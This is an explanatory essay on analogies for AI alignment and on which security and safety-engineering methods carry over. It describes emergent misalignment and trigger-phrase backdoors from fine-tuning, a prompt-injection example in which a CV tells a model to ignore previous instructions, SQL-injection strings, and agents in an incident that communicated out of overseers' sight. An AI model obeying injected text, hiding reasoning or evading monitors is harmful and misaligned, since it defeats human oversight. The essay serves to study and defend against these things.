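The genome wires a few circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat. It also influences values, because it determines which experiences a brain finds rewarding. But Pope thinks that people learn most of what they know and value during their lives. Yudkowsky's own estimate of how much information evolution has stored in the human genome, about 7.5 megabytes or 60 million bits, supports Pope's view. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome holds less than a millionth of a bit for each and can't specify them one by one.

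Evolution therefore works on the top level, while gradient descent works directly on the middle one. In a companion essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope adds that what a generation of animals learns is lost when it dies, and selection only slightly shifts the mix of inherited traits. (The "sharp left turn" is a feared jump in AI abilities without a matching improvement in alignment.) Ancestral humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have favoured circuits that made them value it. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff.

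His main objection, which follows from the table, is that a hunter on the savanna and an office worker in a city are two separately trained systems. They have nearly the same genome, but they learned from different experiences. Suppose developers use the same code to train one network on English and another, from fresh random weights, on French. The fact that the second network produces French doesn't show that the first failed to generalise. Developers worry about whether a single set of weights, trained where people can check its behaviour, will behave as well where they can't. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system tested in two settings, so Pope thinks the evolution comparison makes generalisation look less reliable than it is.

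Pope explains the taste for ice cream the same way. Selection favoured brains that find sugar, fat and salt rewarding. A modern person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more inclined to eat it again, and companies profit by making foods that have this effect. Unsurprisingly, the learner does more of what it was rewarded for. His lesson for alignment is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", which he grants isn't easy.

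### What the replies recover

A commenter under Pope's essay pointed out that this shifts the problem without solving it. In ancestral foods, nourishment always came with sugar, fat or salt, so selection couldn't distinguish a taste for those from a taste for nourishment. Similarly, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers can't tell an honest answer from a flattering one, their ratings will reward both. Another commenter noted that an AI may find an action after training that it never tried before, so training neither rewarded nor discouraged that action.

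Contraception is a harder case for Pope than ice cream because people can decide to use it before they have ever tried it, by reasoning from desires they already have. A deployed AI with fixed weights could also reason its way to doing something new, without any further reward.

One of Pope's allies offered an example that avoids the problem with the levels. People's values don't match what their own brains find rewarding, and this mismatch has developed within billions of individual lifetimes. Most people avoid heroin, for instance, although they know it would feel very good. This is better evidence than evolution that learners don't simply adopt their reward as their goal. It is also less alarming, because many of those people turned out decent.

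Others defend the comparison with evolution by arguing that there is no alternative. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist Doomimir says that human evolution is "our only example" of an outer search producing a general intelligence inside it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since past cases always work somewhat differently. This objection shows that "roughly nothing" is too strong. Evolution proves that a search can produce a mind that understands what the search selected for and doesn't care about it. But one example, known to differ from training at the crucial step, can't show how often that happens.

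The table itself is open to dispute. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points out that neural networks, unlike people, have separate phases of training and use, and that training a broadly capable one takes the whole internet's text. Language models can also pick up a new task within a conversation without changing their weights. One could therefore compare the weights to a genome and the conversation to a lifetime. Pope's pairing still seems better for values, because weights can hold a detailed idea of honesty, which 7.5 megabytes of genome probably can't.

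The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, similarly argues that an AI trained on human writing has human concepts of good and bad available as possible motives. He also observes that evolution involved no testing of its results. Humans weren't hiding their willingness to use contraception, so anyone able to run the experiment could have discovered it early. Developers can run such experiments and learn from them, provided that the AI isn't deceiving them.

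Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, but he denies that doom follows. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, such as taking a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, and still do well on most new pictures. For doom to follow, an AI would have to go wrong catastrophically in the situations that matter. He does take Soares's worry about growth seriously. Giving a thoroughly tested mind new responsibilities is different from also giving it an intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day, and he wants developers to avoid combining the two.

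### Dogs and tigers

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding. Breeders choose which traits to favour and what environment the animals live in, much as developers choose the rewards and the training text. Dogs have stronger hormonal responses to human faces than wolves do, and most breeds that attack people unprompted were bred for aggression. The essay predicts that gradient descent will work even better than breeding, but it also describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners who have more time to play.

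Paul Christiano also prefers breeding to natural selection as a comparison. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability, though the method might fail far beyond it. A MIRI staff member, giving his own view, replied with the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection hid them from deer but not from anyone with human colour vision. Training could similarly produce an AI that looks right on every test its developers think of but is strange in ways they don't check.

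The reply he got was that gradient descent favours simple solutions, so one has to show not only that strange AIs could pass the tests, but also that training would find them before the intended one. The staff member agreed that this preference for simplicity is real and gives some reason for hope, but doubted that it is strong enough to solve the problem. The orange tiger shows what can go wrong when nobody is checking a trait, but how often this happens in networks has to be tested by experiment.

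### Raising a child

Pope thinks researchers would learn more from how children acquire values. He jokes about a parenting manual called *The Security Mindset and Parenting* that would promise parents proof that their children will have exactly the intended goals. A commenter who lives with three small children told him to look into childproofing. Parents do check their homes for things a toddler could swallow. The commenter admitted that this has little to do with values, but added that good teachers also choose examples carefully so that pupils can't infer the wrong rule. Pope's joke is a fair criticism of demanding proof, but not of routinely checking for what could go wrong.

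Pope defends the child-rearing comparison by arguing that brains and language models learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting what comes next and to a lesser extent from reward. If so, we should expect values to come from many ordinary examples and to be broad and somewhat untidy. We should also expect that nobody could instil a single narrow goal, such as duplicating a strawberry. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Belshaw's *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, says humans have always had an alignment problem, because each generation needs decent goals for a world that will have changed. Caregiving is part of how people handle it.

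A child is born with drives, including a readiness to learn from the people who look after it, whereas a neural network starts with random weights. A lizard raised in the same loving home would not develop as a child does. Anyone comparing training to child-rearing therefore needs some reason to think that an AI will respond to good examples as a child does. Its training on human writing provides one, though nobody knows how fully this makes up for the lack of shared biology.

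Inborn drives can also make a parent's job harder. The essay on breeding notes that human brains sometimes make lying, bullying and violence feel good, and parents can't switch that off. Developers, by contrast, choose what to reward. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* divides the human roles differently: the scientists who design learning algorithms are closer to evolution, the engineers who train a model are like parents in its early years, and regulators are like child protection services. An AI company does the work of both evolution and the parents and has far more control than any family, but it is training a newly invented kind of learner.

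Children are also weaker than their parents for years, and when they grow up they live among equals who can punish them. A commenter argued that people refrain from stealing largely because society enforces the rule, and that they often mistreat weaker outsiders, such as farm animals or people in weaker countries. An AI that copied human behaviour perfectly might treat humans as such outsiders. The argument is too gloomy about human motives, since many people are honest even when nobody could catch them. But upbringing offers little evidence about how children would behave if they became vastly more powerful than everyone else.

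Carlsmith thinks AIs may turn out more human-like than people first assume, but he doesn't find this entirely reassuring. A person would find an AI's position very strange and troubling. Developers want to be able to shut an AI down and retrain it. It would be wrong to demand that a human accept such treatment, and an AI with a human-like character might react to it as a human would.

### A test on insecure code

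In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that these comparisons were not designed to explain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original GPT-4o's. On a wider set of questions, the figure was about 6%. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

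Two variations of the experiment help explain the result. Training on the same insecure code produced almost no misalignment when the user's request said the code was for a security class. A model trained to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared was broadly misaligned only when the phrase was present.

The predictions given here for a rocket engineer, a security engineer, an evolutionary biologist and a parent are a thought experiment, since nobody asked them. Hindsight makes it easy to credit them with too much foresight. AI experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

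The rocket engineer would probably have expected, correctly, that a small fault could do wide damage. But a cracked seal breaks the rocket, whereas this model still wrote fluent answers. A guidance error is a closer match because it can send a working rocket the wrong way. Neither fault depends on why the customer wanted the rocket, though.

The security engineer would have expected the model to write unsafe code and might well have thought of the hidden trigger, because back doors are a familiar attack. A test without the trigger phrase would have missed the problem. It is less clear why expertise in software flaws would have led the engineer to predict that the model's answers would include opinions about enslaving humanity.

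Evolutionary biologists know that selecting for one trait often changes others. Soviet researchers who bred foxes for tameness also got some with floppy ears and patchy coats. This fits very well with how the model's new faults spread to unrelated subjects. But those faults were all recognisably bad behaviour, while floppy ears have no moral connection with tameness.

The comparison with child-rearing best explains why training on insecure code changes a model's behavior broadly, but not when the code is presented as classroom material. A boy who spends months secretly selling people faulty locks may come to think of himself as a crook, while a boy who studies faulty locks in class probably won't. Carlsmith suggests a similar mechanism, in which the model behaves as though it had asked what kind of person would write such code. However, no parent would expect a decent adult to start praising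 slavery after a course of bad programming exercises, or to do so only on hearing a certain phrase. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also notes that humans rarely change so drastically.

Later work mostly strengthens the parent's explanation. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports had the same effect, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. The same month, OpenAI researchers identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the model misbehave, and turning it down reduced the misbehaviour. A few hundred examples of good answers were enough to restore a misaligned model, whereas reforming a person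 takes much longer. The version of Betley and colleagues' work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported that the rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in some cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the model learned something much broader than its training examples contained. But what it learned looks like human villainy rather than an alien taste, which fits Pope's view that training on human data makes AIs more like humans. The result also shows how much harm can follow from breaking his rule about not rewarding bad actions, since the examples contained nothing worse than careless-looking code. Developers could reward such code by accident, as they could the cheating in Anthropic's experiment. The security-class explanation worked much like Anthropic's remedy of telling the model that cheating was acceptable. Parents would find both familiar, since a child who learns to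 bluff at cards doesn't usually start lying elsewhere.

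## What security and safety engineers say carries over

AI developers can use the working methods of people who secure software or certify reactors, even if those fields turn out to be poor guides to how hard alignment is. Some of these methods work on almost anything, but others depend on facts about databases or pumps that aren't true of neural networks.

### Nothing is secure by accident

elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, passes on lessons from more than 20 years of attacking and defending computer systems for a living. One is that "security doesn't happen by accident": if nobody designs a system to withstand some kind of failure, it will fail in that way. To get developers thinking about this, elspood asked them to write three "abuser stories" for each new feature. For an online shop, these might ask what happens if a customer orders 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, tries to pay −$100, or types a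 piece of code into the order details.

Neural networks sometimes gain useful properties by accident, so the lesson isn't literally true of them. GPT-3 learned to subtract though nobody designed it to, and most networks still work after their layers are swapped, though nobody trains them for that. But developers can't count on such accidents, and resistance to an attacker's chosen inputs usually doesn't appear this way. The advice to name the property one needs and test for it still carries over.

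elspood also tested the same organisation every year and kept finding the same hole. An attacker could put code into a form, and other visitors' browsers would run it, which is an attack called cross-site scripting. The organisation's programmers kept writing more elaborate filters to block whatever attack elspood had last shown them. The real fix is output encoding, which converts characters such as "<" into codes that a browser displays but doesn't run. It also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

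elspood recommends keeping a list of known attacks, because most people in the software industry understood the fix only after seeing many examples. In the discussion under the post, *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a reader objected that a few people had known the right fix from the beginning. elspood replied that even then the knowledge spread slowly, so we should expect ordinary machine learning engineers to do unsafe things for a long time. Alignment may be worse off, since nobody has yet shown that it has a fix equivalent to output encoding.

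In elspood's experience, the best predictor of a company's rate of security defects was how much its leaders supported security work. One employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. This lesson carries over easily to AI safety because it is about companies rather than code.

elspood's forecast is less convincing. Since people still can't write secure software after decades of practice, elspood expects nothing less than "total annihilation" from an unaligned superintelligence. But the record of web applications shows that companies sell flawed software, and tells us little about what training makes an AI want. elspood partly conceded this in the comments, calling alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and imagining that people might solve it before they solve software security.

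### Published defences that failed

Machine learning has its own history of attack and defence. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. An attacker can find these changes using the same kind of slopes as gradient descent, but adjusting the pixels to raise the loss instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on making the slopes useless. A defence might, for example, round every pixel to one of a few levels before the network processes it. A small change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the slope is zero and the attacker's search has no direction to follow. But the pictures that fool the classifier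 still exist, and Athalye and colleagues found them by replacing steps like the rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the slopes. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures, held up better, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures in a standard test.

Later defences fared little better, even though the problem was well known by then. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 newer defences, whose inventors had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had got past 12 defences for language models. Their attacks worked over 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had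 reported attack success rates near zero.

In a 2025 position paper with Javier Rando and two others, Carlini argued that research had made slow progress even on the toy problem of defending against small changes to pictures, where it is clear what counts as a failure. For language models this is often unclear, so defences are harder to build and evaluate.

This record is about outside attackers, for whom Pope accepts the comparison with security, so it doesn't show that training works against an AI's alignment. But defences like the rounding hid failures from the usual search without removing them, and their inventors couldn't distinguish hidden failures from removed ones with their own tests. This matters even without an attacker, because training an AI not to write down suspicious reasoning might hide a failure in the same way. Anyone who proposes an alignment method should therefore let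 it be tested by someone who knows how it works and wants it to fail.

### Prompt injection is not SQL injection

Security professionals sometimes reject an analogy from their own field. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He had noticed that many colleagues with web security experience assumed the two attacks were alike, and he considers the comparison dangerous.

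SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever name she types into a query:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ann'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, and the query becomes

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's record. The attacker was supposed to supply data, but the database treated part of the input as an instruction.

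Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The website sends the query with a blank where the name should go. The database treats whatever arrives in the blank only as a name to look for, so the programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type. If an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody.

Prompt injection looks similar at first, because data can again become an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system gives a language model each applicant's CV with an instruction to score whether it meets the requirements. One applicant hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

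A database handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model, however, receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, and it does the same kind of calculation on all of them to predict the next token. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any orders inside them. This makes the model likely to ignore such orders but doesn't guarantee it, and an attacker can search for wording that gets through. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much, because people can rephrase an attack in endless ways. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

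He prefers to compare it to another security problem, the "confused deputy", in which someone without special privileges tricks a program that has them into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage.

David C likes the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an assistant that reads email from strangers should be able to do only what its owner would let a stranger do. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce this. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published a related design in 2025, in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and another reads the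 untrusted text but can't use any tools. David C also recommends logging the model's actions, since attackers usually need several tries and failed attempts may reveal them. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

His title adds that prompt injection "may be worse". People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Websites became safer only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, so a similar wave of breaches could follow, and this time there may be no similar fix.

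Pope says that habits from security can mislead people about neural networks. They did in this case, but by making experts too optimistic, because the experts expected a fix. A difference between machine learning and computer security can therefore make a problem harder as well as easier. David C still accepts part of the comparison, since his fear of a wave of breaches comes from the history of SQL injection, but he rejects the inference that the same fix will work here.

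### What it takes to certify a reactor

Safety engineers call their work of justifying confidence in a system assurance. For a rocket or a reactor, it traditionally relies on a specification of what the system must do, parts with known failure rates, and a model that predicts how the whole will behave from how the parts behave. For example, American regulators require a reactor's emergency cooling to keep the metal around the fuel below about 1,204 °C. Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both pumps need. Tests show that each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and that the valve sticks once in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing the cooling is about

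0.001² + 0.00001 = 0.000011

or 11 in a million. The valve accounts for ten of the 11, so a third pump would hardly help, while a second valve in parallel would help a lot.

Nobody can do this calculation for a neural network. Developers can specify some tasks exactly, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, but they have no exact specification of honesty or good judgement. Weights don't wear out, and nobody can say when a particular layer has failed, because nobody assigned it a function. Nobody has a theory that predicts from the weights how the network will behave in new situations, either. Yudkowsky and Soares are referring to this missing theory when they call AIs "grown, not crafted".

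Ordinary software shares part of this problem. Code doesn't wear out, and a bug will cause a failure every time an input triggers it. But programmers can compare code with its specification line by line, and sometimes prove that it meets the specification.

elspood thought such proofs were out of reach in general because of the halting problem, a mathematical result that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop. A commenter answered that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. It can approve programs that it can prove safe, reject those it can prove unsafe, and send the rest back for improvement. elspood agreed, as long as people can define the property they want to prove. They can often do that for software, where a property might be that a program never reads another program's memory. For alignment, the definition is itself a large part of the problem.

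### Safety engineering without failure rates

Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with John Knight showed that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs, has long argued that safety analysis shouldn't start with failure rates, even for ordinary machines. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a control problem, because accidents can happen without any part failing. One of her examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors and software each worked as designed, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

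Leveson's method of analysis, which doesn't require failure rates, begins with the losses people want to prevent. Engineers then map who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators. For each command a controller can give, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon.

The method applies well to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's staff replaced the system that agents had misused and then approved new experiments, but within two days new agents were communicating through the replacement. The method would lead investigators to ask why the staff thought it was safe to approve those experiments. She also says that every controller needs an accurate picture of what it controls, and this is harder to get if an AI gives misleading reports about its own work.

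Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, worries that AI developers use the terms of safety engineering without its rigor. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she objects to equating safety with alignment to developers' intentions. A medical chatbot could do exactly what its makers intended and still kill a patient if they were wrong about the correct dose. She wants developers to define a system's operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as dry roads in daylight. Engineers can then list the hazards in those conditions and decide how much risk is acceptable. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limits, so nobody can do this for all its uses at once.

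Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, draws on the study of complex systems, such as ecosystems and economies, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts. In 2022, he and Thomas Woodside argued that neural networks and the organisations that build them are complex systems. They concluded that researchers should not expect to work everything out from theory in advance, and should give more attention to the safety culture of AI companies. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), recommends several layers of defence, since each will have flaws.

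Leveson and Hendrycks agree that engineers can't make a system safe just by making each part reliable. Khlaaf is stricter, and argues that layers of defence don't justify calling a system safe until somebody has said what it is for. She seems right about the word "safe", but developers can still use Hendrycks's layers of defence to lower the risk from a system that doesn't meet her standard.

### Safety cases

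Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in particular conditions. They report that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggested that AI companies and governments could use them for the most advanced systems. A safety case has to explain why the steps a developer has taken make the system safe enough, whereas a checklist only records those steps. Both papers tie the claim of safety to a particular context, which Khlaaf also asks for.

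Apollo Research has agreed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). They could serve as the outline of a small safety case. Its main claim might be that the models won't covertly work against OpenAI during internal use without anyone noticing, and it would rest on these:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's intentions.
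2. Strong tests don't provoke subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo's evidence includes training data, test results and monitoring records. Writing out the argument like this shows where it is weak. OpenAI knows whether models have attempted subversion largely through its monitoring, so claim 3 depends heavily on claim 4. Claim 2 is also weak if the models can recognise tests. Much of the argument would then depend on the claim about training, and a reviewer would know to examine that claim most closely. A safety case is useful in this way even when nobody can assign it a probability.

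In late September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that these safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds new complexity.

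The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes OpenAI's guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating and would track whether models recognise when they are being tested. Automated graders wouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. Developers would use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own isolated test environments, keep records that agents can't alter, and pause a run automatically when monitors raise a serious alarm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model.

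That narrow scope makes a safety case more feasible. The claim "Agents in this training run can't reach the internet" concerns one set of computers, and engineers can try to disprove it, whereas "This model is safe for everyone to use" covers more situations than anyone could list. The containment part of the guidelines is therefore the closest to traditional safety engineering.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the full guidelines "a good aspirational list" but doubted that following all of them would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of risks, which can have the same defect as the filters that elspood kept getting past. He would also count it as an incident when a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. This addition is sensible because good containment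 could otherwise make a badly misaligned model look safe.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases. It required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential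 information from its reports, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

These reviews take time, so elspood's lesson about incentives applies to them too. OpenAI said that its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. At the end of November, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI called for common industry standards so that companies that spend longer on testing and security don't lose out to faster rivals.

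### Which methods carry over

| Method | What it needs | Does it carry over to neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating risk from the failure rates of parts | Separate parts with known rates | No |
| Formal proof | An exact statement of the property | For the code around the network and some narrow properties, but not for good values |
| Removing a whole class of flaws, as parameterised queries do | A boundary that the system always enforces | Not inside today's language models, though code outside them can enforce one |
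| Abuser stories | People who can imagine misuse | Yes |
| Limiting privileges | Control of the model's tools and computers | Yes, while that control lasts |
| Leveson's analysis of control | Knowledge of who controls what | Yes |
| Records that agents can't alter | Storage outside the agents' reach | Yes |
| Attacks by outsiders | Access, and a reason to look hard | Yes, but they may miss failures |
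| Safety cases | Claims specific enough to test | The form does, but the strength depends on the evidence |

The methods in the first three rows can give very high confidence, but they mostly fail inside a neural network. Most of the others limit what an AI can do or help people notice when it goes wrong. They provide little evidence about what the AI is trying to do, and some would stop working if it gained control of the machines that enforce them. They are well worth using on today's systems, but they can't replace evidence that training produces the intended aims.

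Having outsiders attack alignment proposals only works if people are willing to do it. elspood suggested paying people for every flaw they find in a proposal, and raising the payment until somebody finds one. A commenter had already offered $1,000 to anyone who could change his view, and nobody had taken him up on it. He thought people gain status by solving alignment, while those who point out flaws mostly annoy others. elspood thought a public leaderboard and a steady supply of bounties would attract more people than one person's offer.

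OpenAI has partly avoided this shortage by having teams of its strongest models attack its containment. These models are cheap and can work without rest, but a model may have the same blind spots as the one it is testing, and a misaligned one might not report everything it finds. elspood also warned that when human attackers run out of ideas, the builders may mistake the lack of new attacks for success.
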